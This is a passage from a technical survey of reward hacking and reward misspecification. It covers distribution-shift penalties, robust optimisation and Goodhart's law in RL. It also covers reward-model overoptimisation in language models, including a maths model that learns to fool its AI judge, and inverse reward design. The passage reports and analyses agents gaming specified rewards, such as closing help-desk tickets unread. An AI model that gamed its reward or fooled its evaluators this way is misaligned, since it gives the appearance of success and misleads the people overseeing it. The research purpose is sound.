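The χ² penalty on visits prevented the collapse everywhere, but the improvement it allowed varied widely. In traffic and glucose control, the agent achieved about 85% of the improvement over the reference policy that training on the true reward gave, but in the Covid simulation it achieved only 11%. The experimenters also used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength, λ, which a developer without that reward could not do. The theory gives λ in terms of *r*, but measuring *r* requires true rewards for at least a sample of the reference policy's behaviour.

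### Preparing for the worst true reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, from April 2026, sharpens the guarantee by asking which true reward would be the worst for a given policy. Any true reward with correlation *r* has the standardised form

$$z_{\text{true}}=r\,z_{\text{spec}}+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;u$$

where *u* is some function with variance 1 that is uncorrelated with the specified reward under the reference policy. An imaginary adversary chooses *u* to hurt the agent as much as possible. If *g* is the specified gain in standard deviations, the worst possible true gain is

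$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

Subtracting *g*² makes this version less pessimistic. Part of the change in visits lines up with the specified reward, and the adversary can't use that part because *u* must be uncorrelated with the specified reward. For the policy in the middle row of the help-desk table, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.22 to 0.36, which equals the actual gain. They are equal because, with only three ways to handle a ticket, just two true rewards fit the known mean, spread and correlation, and the actual one is the worse of the two. The policy that maximises the new guarantee closes 3.9% of tickets unread and gains 0.38.

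In simulations of traffic, Covid policy, glucose control, tomato watering and chatbot training, agents trained this way had better worst-case returns than those trained with the earlier penalty, and their true returns were competitive. Part of the difference came from better estimation. A neural network estimates how much more often the agent visits each state than the reference policy does. The earlier method undertrained this network, so agents still visited states that the reference policy never did. Training the network for longer reduced these visits even with the old objective.

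The worst-case scores exclude runs that reached such places, because the adversary could make the true reward there arbitrarily low. The scores therefore don't measure the danger outside familiar behaviour, although the paper separately reports how often agents went there. The method also needs a value for *r*. The experimenters tried several and kept the one with the best worst-case return, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

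### When no penalty strength works

A penalty for leaving familiar behaviour lowers performance whenever the best policy is unfamiliar. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (June 2026), Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski measured this loss in four small gridworlds. In one, an agent should collect diamonds instead of rocks, but a switch makes rocks appear worth ten times as much as diamonds. In another, stepping on a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato.

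For each gridworld they trained a safe policy in a version without the exploit, a good policy on the true reward and a hacking policy on the specified reward. They then asked whether any λ gives the good policy a higher penalised score than both others. Write *J* for a policy's specified return and *D* for its distance from the safe policy. If the hacking policy is further from the safe policy than the good one is, λ must satisfy

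$$\frac{J_{\text{hack}}-J_{\text{good}}}{D_{\text{hack}}-D_{\text{good}}}<\lambda<\frac{J_{\text{good}}-J_{\text{safe}}}{D_{\text{good}}}$$

Suppose the good policy earns 2 more than the safe one at a distance of 1, and the hacking policy earns 10 more than the good one at a distance of 2. Then λ must be above 10 for the good policy to beat the hacking one, but below 2 for it to beat the safe one, so no λ works. No λ works either if the hacking policy earns more than the good one and is no further away.

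Opryshko and colleagues repeated the test with ten training runs per gridworld and two ways of turning the learned action values into policies. A softmax policy favours better actions in proportion to an exponential of their value, and an ε-greedy policy takes the best action except for an occasional random one. The table gives the share of runs in which a suitable λ existed:

| Policies | Distance | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Rocks and diamonds |
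|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

With softmax policies, no penalty strength separated the good policy from the others in three of the four gridworlds. The ε-greedy results are more mixed, and the penalty failed throughout only in the rocks and diamonds gridworld. However, the test scores three finished policies and doesn't train an agent with the penalty. An agent trained that way might settle on a fourth policy that is better than the safe one but not the best, as happened in the Covid simulation in *Correlated Proxies*. The guarantee doesn't extend to finding the best policy, so these results don't contradict it.

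Opryshko and colleagues propose filtering the agent's experience instead. Before learning from a surprising experience, the agent simulates further training with and without it, and discards the experience if its current reward model predicts a worse outcome with it. The method did about as well as training on the true reward in all four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. But it needs initial data without hacking, and in the tomato task it worked only with a transition model whose predictions the bucket could not distort. It would also fail if the initial reward model already rewarded the exploit, as in the boat race, where power-ups earned points from the start.

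### Goodhart's law in the polytope of policies

Goodhart's law is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies a specific form of it, in which the true return first rises and then falls as the agent optimises the specified reward. Its explanation uses the same geometry as STARC. Each policy is a point in a polytope, each reward is an arrow, and the angle θ between two arrows measures how far apart the rewards are once differences due to shaping and redistribution are removed.

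The agent moves along the specified arrow until it reaches a side of the polytope, then slides along it. If θ is less than 90 degrees, the first stretch also raises the true return, but the slide may lower it.

A second help desk shows the whole path. A thorough reply is worth 1, and brief replies and unread closures are worth nothing. The specified reward is correct except that it gives 1.2 for closing a ticket unread. The angle between the two rewards is 69 degrees, and the agent starts by choosing at random:

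| Stage | Brief | Thorough | Unread | Specified return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Reaches a side | 0% | 45% | 55% | 1.11 | 0.45 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.20 | 0 |

At first the agent replaces brief replies with thorough replies and unread closures, and the true return rises. Once no brief replies remain, it can increase the specified reward only by replacing thorough replies with unread closures.

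The true return can fall along a side only if θ is larger than the angle between the specified arrow and the line perpendicular to that side. That angle is 9 degrees here, so the return would not have fallen for any true reward within 9 degrees of the specified one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that each turn slows the growth of the specified return or leaves it unchanged. The agent's direction therefore moves further from the specified arrow as training continues, and a fall becomes more likely.

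This leads to a stopping rule for a designer who knows an upper limit θ on the angle. The agent should stop at the first policy π_*i* from which the next step satisfies

$$\frac{J_{\text{spec}}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\text{spec}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \mu_{i+1}-\mu_i\rVert}<\sin\theta\;\lVert R_{\text{spec}}\rVert$$

where μ_*i* lists the policy's visits and ‖*R*_spec‖ is the length of the specified arrow within the polytope. The left-hand side is the specified return gained per unit of distance. With a limit of 10 degrees, the agent stops when this rate drops below 17% of its maximum, which is the 80-degree limit from the discussion of STARC. At the second help desk the rate is 0.91 until the agent reaches the side and 0.14 afterwards. The threshold is 0.85, so the agent stops at the side, with the highest true return on its path.

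The rule is pessimistic because it stops the agent as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall. Another true reward, also 69 degrees from the specified arrow but on the opposite side, would give unread closures the highest score. If that were the true reward, the agent would still stop at the same point and miss a large gain.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true return falls during optimisation in random environments, grids, grids with cliffs and branching trees. They drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward and blended the other into it in steps to create specified rewards at different distances. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return rose and then fell. When the angle between the specified and true rewards was larger, the true return peaked earlier and tended to fall further. The number of states made no significant difference.

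The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it also gave up true return, on average about 10% in random environments, 20% in trees, 30% in ordinary grids and 44% in grids with cliffs. Most cases had no fall to prevent, so stopping early could only reduce return in them. Among the cases with a fall, according to the researchers' fitted line, stopping early increased true return on average only if the fall would have exceeded about a fifth of the achievable range. The rule makes sense when a fall would be unacceptable, but not as a way to raise average performance. If the assumed limit on the angle is too small, the rule may not prevent the fall.

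### Should every state count equally?

The rule's usefulness depends on whether anyone can find a limit on the angle. This was the main point of dispute when LessWrong users discussed a post introducing the paper, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. John Wentworth objected that Goodhart's law is about "generalization, not approximation". If a specified reward is close to the true one everywhere, maximising it gives a nearly optimal result, as the bound of 2*e*/(1 − γ) shows. In the standard examples, the specified reward is close to the true one only at first. When the British offered a bounty for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes, and the number of dead snakes stopped being even a rough measure of what the government wanted. In Wentworth's view, a theory that begins by limiting the angle between the rewards assumes that this problem doesn't arise.

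Oliver Hayman, who co-wrote the paper, attributed the disagreement to the choice of distribution. The angle gives every state and action the same weight, as if the agent visited them uniformly at random. Two rewards can therefore look close on the behaviour of people who simply kill snakes but be far apart by this angle. Another commenter called the uniform distribution a very weird choice, since two rewards might agree on a vast number of improbable states and disagree on the few that matter. Hayman replied that the choice follows from the mathematics, and that it captures something about generalisation because a small angle requires the rewards to agree across most states and actions.

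The original help desk illustrates Hayman's point. The correlation between its rewards under the reference policy is 0.62, the cosine of a 52-degree angle. If all three ways of handling a ticket are weighted equally, the angle is 136 degrees, so the rewards are closer to opposite than to identical. Equal weighting reveals the error about unread tickets, which is barely visible in the reference policy's data.

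Both weightings give valid guarantees, and the mathematics is almost the same. The correlation *r* is the cosine of an angle that weights each state-action pair by how often the reference policy visits it. With this weighting, the matching distance between two policies is √χ² instead of the ordinary straight-line distance. A designer can estimate *r* from familiar behaviour, but the resulting guarantee weakens quickly as the agent does unfamiliar things. The equally weighted angle also covers unfamiliar behaviour, but a designer can't determine its size from familiar behaviour.

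Another commenter expected early stopping to be useless because it would come too soon. In a Mario game with a reward for moving right, early training also makes Mario more likely to fall into a pit, so an agent that had to allow for the possibility that the true reward was for falling into pits would stop before the first obstacle. Someone replied that a limit on the angle can rule out such a reward, but conceded that how to obtain the limit is a big question. Hayman thinks the results are most useful when developers can keep checking the true reward during training. The agent would optimise until the stopping point, and the developers would then collect more human judgements, which would reduce the angle and let training continue.

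### Overoptimised reward models

Another objection in the thread was that training a language model is probably very unlike moving straight through a polytope of visits, so researchers have studied language models directly. The simplest method is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's Law* recommends it for such studies because it performs reliably and is easy to analyse. With WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, choosing the best of 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning.

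For best-of-*n*, the chi-squared divergence from the original model is (*n* − 1)²/(2*n* − 1), if no two responses tie. We can therefore calculate what a good reward model guarantees. Suppose its scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward among the original model's responses to a prompt. In standard deviations, the gains are:

| Responses sampled | Gain in score | √χ² | True gain, worst case | True gain, errors unrelated to score |
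|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.81 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | 0.70 | 1.59 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 5.59 | −0.10 | 2.11 |

The last two columns describe reward models with the same correlation. In the last column, the errors are spread evenly over all scores, and more selection always helps. In the other, which is the worst case, the errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring responses, and the gain has disappeared by 64 samples. A developer can't tell from the correlation alone which case their reward model is closer to.

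In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, trained smaller reward models on its judgements and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. According to Karwowski and colleagues' summary, the true score rose and then fell, and the fall was gentler for larger reward models and for those trained on more data. For best-of-*n*, the true score followed *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model and α and β are fitted constants, so it peaks at *d* = α/(2β).

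These curves became a standard picture of overoptimisation, but their "true" reward was itself a model. *Correlated Proxies* used the same kind of set-up but did not train a language model directly on the stand-in for the true reward, having found that enough optimisation could exploit the stand-in too.

In recent work, a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons (those left out of its training data) has only partly predicted the quality of the chatbot it trains. *RewardBench 2* and *R-Align* found that accuracy is a good guide to best-of-*n* selection but a less reliable one to training. This fits the idea that distance from familiar behaviour matters. Best-of-*n* with a small *n* picks from responses that the original model would plausibly write, whereas training can make responses common that the original model would almost never have written, and few held-out comparisons contain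 such responses.

Accuracy on the chatbot's current responses would be more informative, but measuring it requires new human judgements throughout training. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look for a sign of inaccuracy that is easier to measure. They reason that two very similar responses should have similar true rewards, so a reward model that scores them very differently must be wrong about at least one. An agent that exploits such an error is at a sharp peak of the specified reward, where small changes to the agent greatly change its score.

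They therefore add a penalty on the size of the training gradient, or how steeply the expected score changes with the language model's parameters. In their experiments, this size correlated with the reward model's accuracy on current responses. When a small model learned to solve maths problems under an AI judge, the gradient grew just as the model began to fool the judge and its true performance collapsed. Penalising the gradient prevented the collapse and worked better than the usual KL penalty across a range of language-model tasks.

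Ackermann and colleagues prove the link between sharp peaks and errors only for continuous actions, not for text. Their method can also miss broad errors. If a reward model overrates a whole style of response by about the same amount, the peak is flat and the gradient does not reveal the error.

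## What does inverse reward design assume about the gap?

Inverse reward design (IRD), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, changes how an agent interprets its specified reward, whereas a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour limits how far the agent pursues it. The agent treats the specified reward as evidence and infers which true rewards the designer might have had in mind. To make this inference, IRD assumes that the specified and true rewards favour roughly the same behaviour in the training environment, but not that their weights are close.

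### The reward design problem and its inverse

IRD starts from the reward design problem, which Singh and colleagues described in 2010. It has four parts:

- the true reward, which the designer knows only implicitly
- the training environment
- the set of rewards that the designer could write
- a model of how the agent will behave in the training environment under each of those rewards

The designer has to choose an available reward that makes the agent earn a high true return. Singh and colleagues studied agents with limited abilities, for which the best reward to specify can differ from the true one. IRD instead assumes that the designer has limited abilities, and that the specified reward differs from the true one because designers make mistakes.

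In the inverse problem, the agent knows which reward the designer picked and has to infer a probability distribution over possible true rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true reward need not be in the set the designer chose from, so a designer who can write only simple rewards may still have a complicated goal.

One assumption about the designer links the two problems. The better the behaviour that a reward produces in the training environment, as judged by the true reward, the more likely the designer is to write it. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, an AI risk research podcast, Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a household robot company that builds a warehouse imitating many kinds of home. Its engineers adjust the reward until the robot behaves well there. The finished reward is good evidence about what the company wants in those homes, but poor evidence about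 anything the warehouse lacked.

To interpret a reward in this way, the agent must know the environment the designer wrote it for. In their analysis of catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues instead treat the specified reward as independent of the environment once the true reward is fixed.

### The likelihood and the posterior

Let *w̃* be the specified weights, and let φ̃ be the average feature counts of an agent that follows them in the training environment *M̃*. If the true weights are *w*, the true return of this behaviour is *w* · φ̃. IRD gives the probability that the designer writes *w̃* as

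$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M)=\frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\varphi)}{\tilde Z(w)},\qquad \tilde Z(w)=\int \exp\big(\beta\, w\cdot\varphi(\tilde w')\big)\,d\tilde w'$$

The integral covers every reward *w̃′* that the designer could have written, and φ(*w̃′*) stands for the feature counts each would have produced. This is the noisily rational model again, except that the person now chooses a reward instead of a path. Bayes' rule turns the likelihood into a posterior, which is the probability of each possible true reward given the specified one:

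$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\varphi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\;P(w)$$

*P*(*w*) is the prior, the probability the agent assigns to *w* before seeing the specified reward. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. If β is 0, the designer picks a reward at random, so the agent learns nothing from it. If β is large, the designer almost always picks a reward that produces nearly the best possible behaviour in training.

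Suppose Carla writes −6 for grass and tests her robot in the yard with the dirt path and the lawn. To keep the example simple, suppose that only the weight on grass is in doubt, that the robot always takes the best route under its specified reward, and that half of the rewards she could have written lead to each route. The table shows how likely a designer with a given true weight is to write a reward that leads to the dirt path:

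| True weight on grass | Truly better route | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Lawn | 3% | Almost 0% |
| −4.5 | Dirt path, narrowly | 52% | 60% |
| −6 | Dirt path | 83% | Almost 100% |
| −60 | Dirt path | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The likelihood of Carla's reward is proportional to these figures. IRD therefore nearly rules out a true weight of −1, because a designer who minded grass that little would have wanted the robot to cross the lawn. It can't rule out −60. With β = 1, it even slightly favours −60 over the −6 that Carla wrote, because a designer who hated grass that much would have been less likely to accept a reward that sent the robot across it.

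Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that an agent should consider two rewards equally likely if they produce similar behaviour in training. The formula only approximates this. True weights of −4.5 and −60 both make the dirt path the better route, but −60 has nearly twice the support when β is 1. The difference shrinks as β grows.

The likelihood also depends on β and *w* only through their product. A skilled designer with mild preferences can therefore have the same likelihood as a less skilled one with strong preferences, so the agent can't learn the scale of the true reward without assuming a value for β.

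### Two ways to avoid the costly integral

The integral *Z̃*(*w*) prevents IRD from favouring rewards that are high whatever the agent does. Adding 100 to the true return of every route would multiply both exp(β*w* · φ̃) and *Z̃*(*w*) by e^(100β), so the likelihood wouldn't change.

*Z̃*(*w*) takes a lot of computation because the agent must solve a planning problem for each reward in the integral to find the behaviour it produces. The integral also changes with *w*, so the agent can't ignore it as it could a constant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose two approximations.

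The first replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of weight vectors *w*ᵢ, plus a term for the candidate itself:

$$\hat Z(w)=\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\varphi_w)+\sum_i \exp(\beta\, w\cdot\varphi_i)$$

Here φ_*w* and φ_*i* are the feature counts from maximising *w* and *w*ᵢ. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' published formula has no β in the first term, which is probably an oversight.) They found that including the candidate *w* in the sum helped. Without it, a small sample may contain no behaviour that does well under *w*, which makes the sum too small and gives *w* too much support.

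The second approximation integrates over the paths ξ that the agent could take instead of the rewards that the designer could write:

$$\hat P(w\mid\tilde w)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\exp(w\cdot\tilde\varphi)}{\int\exp(w\cdot\varphi(\xi))\,d\xi}\right)^{\beta}P(w)$$

This is inverse reinforcement learning with imaginary demonstrations. The agent works out how the specified reward would make it behave in the training environment, treats that behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and infers a reward from them. The better the designer, the larger β is.

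The approximations don't always agree. In the yard with β = 5, the original formula gives nearly equal support to true weights of −6 and −60, but the version with imaginary demonstrations gives −6 only 39% as much support as −60. A noisy expert who merely disliked grass would probably have crossed the lawn at least once in five runs, so five runs along the dirt path suggest a stronger dislike.

### A lava weight of 0 or −10

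Alice's training environment contained no lava, so every behaviour in it has a lava count of zero. The true weight on lava is therefore multiplied by zero in the numerator of the likelihood and throughout *Z̃*(*w*). The likelihood is the same whether the true weight is 0 or −10, whatever the value of β.

A natural alternative is to assume that the true weights lie near the specified ones. A Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on each specified weight expresses this:

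$$P(\tilde w_i\mid w_i)\;\propto\;\exp\left(-\frac{(w_i-\tilde w_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The spread σ says how large an error is typical. If Alice's reward gives lava a weight of 0, the support for a true weight of 0 exceeds the support for −10 by a factor of exp(100/2σ²). The last column shows what the agent concludes if it considered the two weights equally likely beforehand:

| Assumption | Support for 0 relative to −10 | Probability that lava is worth −10 |
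|---|---|---|
| IRD | 1 | 50% |
| Gaussian, spread 5 | e² ≈ 7.4 | 12% |
| Gaussian, spread 1 | e⁵⁰ ≈ 5 × 10²¹ | Practically 0% |

With a spread of 1, the agent is virtually certain that lava is harmless, because Alice did not mention it. The Gaussian assumes that she chose every weight with equal care, including the one for lava, which she never considered.

A larger spread reduces this overconfidence, but the agent also learns less from the weights that Alice did test. In Carla's yard, a Gaussian with a spread of 5 gives a true grass weight of −1 about 61% as much support as it gives −6, even though Carla would have seen her robot take the wrong route in training if the true weight were −1. The same Gaussian practically excludes −60, which her tests could not rule out.

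### When the parameter assumption is reasonable

IRD discards information if the designer knows more than the tests reveal. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give an example in which an assistant has to book one of four flights:

| Price | Duration |
|---|---|
| $1 | 9 hours |
| $2 | 5 hours |
| $6 | 2 hours |
| $9 | 1 hour |

Suppose a traveller writes that an hour is worth $1, and the assistant correctly picks the $2 flight. This choice would be right for any value of an hour between $0.25 and $1.33, so IRD hardly distinguishes between values well inside that range. But if the traveller knows what an hour is worth, the stated $1 is a direct measurement, and the assistant should assume that the true value is close to it, particularly if the next set of flights requires a finer choice.

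The parameter assumption is also reasonable when errors affect each weight separately, as typos would. Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied how to combine two conflicting rewards. They compared methods that work with the weights, including a Gaussian one, with methods based on the resulting behaviour. In one test, a kitchen robot could turn its flour into pasta, or into dough for cake or toast. One reward valued cake at 3 and toast at 0, the other valued cake at 0 and toast at 3, and both valued pasta at 1.

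If each weight may be wrong separately, cake and toast might both be worth 0, so the robot should save the flour in case pasta is best, as the Gaussian method did. A method derived from IRD made dough, because one reward led to cake and the other to toast, and both need dough. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider each response desirable under its own assumption about where the errors come from.

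In another test, both rewards gave cake a positive weight, one of 1 and the other of about 0.1. Six of the seven methods led to a cake being baked, but the Gaussian method did not. Its distribution for the true weight had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so it assigned a 22% probability that cake was undesirable, even though both rewards implied the same behaviour.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) modelled the true reward with a Gaussian centred on the specified reward, but raised an objection to this. People usually give a robot a reward because they want it to change one thing in a home they otherwise like as it is. The specified reward covers that one thing and leaves out most of what they care about, so it predictably differs from the true reward. Yet the Gaussian must give the specified reward high probability, or the robot won't do its task. In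 three small simulated environments, the Gaussian method did about as well as adding the specified reward to one inferred from the state of the home, though adding was perhaps slightly more robust.

An agent could combine the two assumptions by treating a weight as roughly right if the feature varied in training and the designer had reason to think about it, and using a broad prior otherwise. It would still need information about which features the designer had considered.

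### What the prior decides

Training provides no evidence about lava, so the posterior for its weight is the same as the prior, provided the prior treats lava as unrelated to the other features. The agent can learn from IRD that Alice's tests did not settle the weight on lava, but any belief that lava is probably bad has to come from elsewhere.

A conference reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what to do about the prior, but acknowledged that no answer would suit every case. Hadfield-Menell told the AXRP podcast that the paper used a Gaussian prior "because we're being lazy" and that a better one would allow for rare, very large failures. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that this would not be enough if very large benefits were just as likely, so the prior would have to make very large failures more likely than benefits of that size.

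The prior must also include a reward close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that describes terrain by its red, green and blue colour values. A weighted sum of these values probably could not rank dirt, grass and lava correctly, so the posterior would contain no suitable reward, however carefully the designer had tested the robot.

### Why the agent plans for a bad case

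An agent with a posterior still has to decide what to do. The obvious choice is to maximise the average reward, but averaging discards the uncertainty that IRD was meant to provide. Because returns are linear in the weights, the average return of a path is its return under the average weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[w\cdot\varphi(\xi)\big]=\mathbb{E}_w[w]\cdot\varphi(\xi)$$

Suppose a shortcut across one lava cell saves the robot 3 units of reward, and the possible weights on lava are 10, 0 and −10, all equally likely. Their average is 0, so the robot drives through the lava, just as it would if it took Alice's reward literally. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell said that, from the robot's point of view, the unknown terrain might as well be a magic carpet that carries it straight to the gold. If the prior favoured negative weights, the average would be negative and the robot might avoid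 the lava, but it would still ignore how uncertain the weight was.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning. The agent draws a set of weight vectors from the posterior and chooses the path with the best return under the worst of them:

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_\xi\;\min_{w\in\{w_i\}}\;w\cdot\varphi(\xi)$$

In the lava example, the shortcut loses 7 compared with the detour in the worst case, so the robot takes the detour. But its choice also depends on the prior. If lava's weight has a Gaussian prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the worst of 20 samples is typically about −1.9, and the robot drives through the lava to save 3. With a standard deviation of 10, the worst is typically about −19, and the robot takes the detour.

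A more cautious version finds the worst weights separately at each step. Suppose one sampled reward gives two unfamiliar terrains 10 and −10, while another gives them −10 and 10. A path through one cell of each totals 0 under both rewards, but −20 if the agent takes the worst case at each step.

In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version much more robust. They suspect this is because the agent has only a limited sample of rewards. When it judges a whole path at once, a single sampled reward has to assign a low value to every dangerous terrain, but when it judges each step separately, the low value for each terrain can come from a different sample.

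Worst-case planning is hard to justify for anyone who thinks an agent should maximise expected utility. Hadfield-Menell defends it as a rough way to include prior knowledge that the Gaussian prior doesn't represent, which is that unfamiliar situations can contain catastrophes or dead ends.

### Worst cases need a reference point

Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that his first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed", and that it took him a long time to find out why. Like comparisons between clips, IRD's evidence doesn't determine the absolute level of a reward. If one sampled reward is 100 lower than another for every path, the two fit the evidence equally well. This constant doesn't affect which path is best under either reward, but it can make one reward the worst case for every path, and the agent then ignores the other.

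To fix this, the designer must choose a reference point that has the same value under every sampled reward, and the choice affects the robot's behaviour. Suppose a robot can either cross a strip of unfamiliar ground or wait. Crossing is 6 better than waiting under one sampled reward and 1 worse under another. If waiting counts as 0 under both, the worst case for crossing is −1, so the robot waits. If crossing counts as 0 under both, the worst case for waiting is −6, so the robot crosses. The robot picks the reference option unless the alternative is better under every sampled reward.

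The reference point therefore determines what the agent does when it doesn't know what to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three:

- **The starting state.** A robot that is very uncertain tries to stay where it is.
- **The average features in training.** The robot tries to produce the same feature counts as it would have in the training environment.
- **All possible paths.** The robot subtracts log ∫ exp(*w* · φ(ξ)) *d*ξ from each path's reward, which allows for how much reward is available under *w*. It then prefers paths that do well relative to the alternatives under every sampled reward.

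The training features worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps and the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to depend on the situation. A robot that falls back on familiar behaviour needs that behaviour to be available and safe.

Later work used an expert as the reference. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) subtracts the expert's return from the agent's under each sampled reward, then optimises the average of the worst outcomes instead of the single worst one. According to *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), the agent can then imitate the expert where it is uncertain about the reward and try to do better where it is confident.

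### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD with risk-averse planning in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot moves in four directions to reach a target. Apart from targets, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured how often the robot entered at least one lava cell, and compared a robot that took its specified reward literally with robots that used one of the two approximations.

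In the side-effect test, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. Training did not constrain the weight on lava, so the sampled rewards gave it different weights, and the risk-averse robot went around the lava.

In the sensor test, the robot had two sensors that each identified dirt, grass and targets. The sensors always agreed in training, so rewards based on either one, or on any mixture of the two, led to the same behaviour. On the test maps, the first sensor classified lava as grass and the second classified it as a target. A robot that literally optimised a reward based on the second sensor might head for the lava. The IRD robot used both sensors and favoured a target that both identified. The test imitates games such as the boat race, where collecting points and winning go together until the agent finds a way to collect points without winning.

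These two tests are artificial because a designer who forgets about lava won't build a feature for it. In two harder tests, the robot saw only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a different distribution for each terrain. The designer intended rewards of 1 for targets, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and specified them in one of two ways:

- **Raw observations.** A linear model learned to predict the intended rewards directly from the 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains.
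- **Classifier.** A classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the robot received the reward for that label.

In both versions the specified reward for lava was arbitrary, because neither model had seen any.

IRD reduced the number of runs that entered lava in both of the simpler tests. It also worked with raw observations, even though the robot had no feature for lava. Training constrained only some combinations of the 50 weights, so the sampled rewards could match on dirt and grass but differ on lava.

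With a classifier, every robot entered lava more often. A map usually has several lava cells, and the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one of them for a target. IRD also had a harder inference problem. It searched for a weighted sum of the 50 numbers that would explain the robot's training behaviour, but that behaviour came from the classifier's labels, which are not a weighted sum of those numbers.

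These results show that the method can work when the programmers control the whole problem, but the experiments left out much of what matters in practice. They did not test IRD's assumption about how designers behave, because a program picked the specified rewards at random in the simpler tests and the experimenters chose the reward values themselves in the harder ones. One conference reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper wanted to see a realistic task with a reward from a human. The experimenters also used the side-effect and sensor set-ups to choose the best planning method, so the results on those two tests may be better than they would be on new ones.

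The outcome measure counted only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score, and a robot that took a long detour would not lose points for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, and they expect that robots will need to ask the designer about unfamiliar things. The Lavaland experiment could not show this drawback of risk aversion because lava was the only unfamiliar terrain.

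## Where does inverse reward design's assumption fail, and what has been tried?

Inverse reward design (IRD) treats a specified reward as evidence that the behaviour it produced in training was good. The inference can go wrong if any of these conditions fails:

- The designer found a reward that works in the training environment.
- The agent knows what that environment contained.
- The designer correctly predicted how the agent would act.
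- The designer's mistakes are independent of one another.
- At least one reward that the agent considers is close to the true one.

Most of the proposed remedies ask the designer for more information.

### When the reward fails in training

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards. The experts typically judged how good each action was in each state, but an agent maximises the total reward. Suppose a designer gives a robot 10 for reaching the gate and 1 for every step on the path, which looks sensible step by step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a robot that walks back and forth on the path forever collects a discounted total of 100, so it never goes to the gate. If the designer doesn't notice, IRD will infer that she probably wanted the robot to do this. Assuming a less skilled designer, with a lower β, makes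 the agent less sure of that wrong inference, but the agent also learns less from the parts of the reward that work.

A reward can also fail because it has to work in many environments at once, and a change that fixes the behaviour in one may break it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward *w̃*ᵢ for each environment *M̃*ᵢ. The agent then multiplies the IRD likelihoods:

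$$P(w\mid \text{all } N \text{ rewards and environments})\;\propto\;P(\tilde w_1\mid w,\tilde M_1)\times\dots\times P(\tilde w_N\mid w,\tilde M_N)\times P(w)$$

Suppose Carla writes one reward for the original yard, where she wants the robot on the dirt path, and another for the yard with ten dirt cells, where she wants it to cross the lawn. The dirt path is better in the first yard if the true weight on grass is below about −4.4, and the lawn is better in the second if the weight is above about −12. Together, the two rewards practically rule out a weight of −60, which the first reward alone could not. Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude in their paper on invariance that most kinds of data leave much the same ambiguity about a reward within one environment, but that data from several environments could reduce it.

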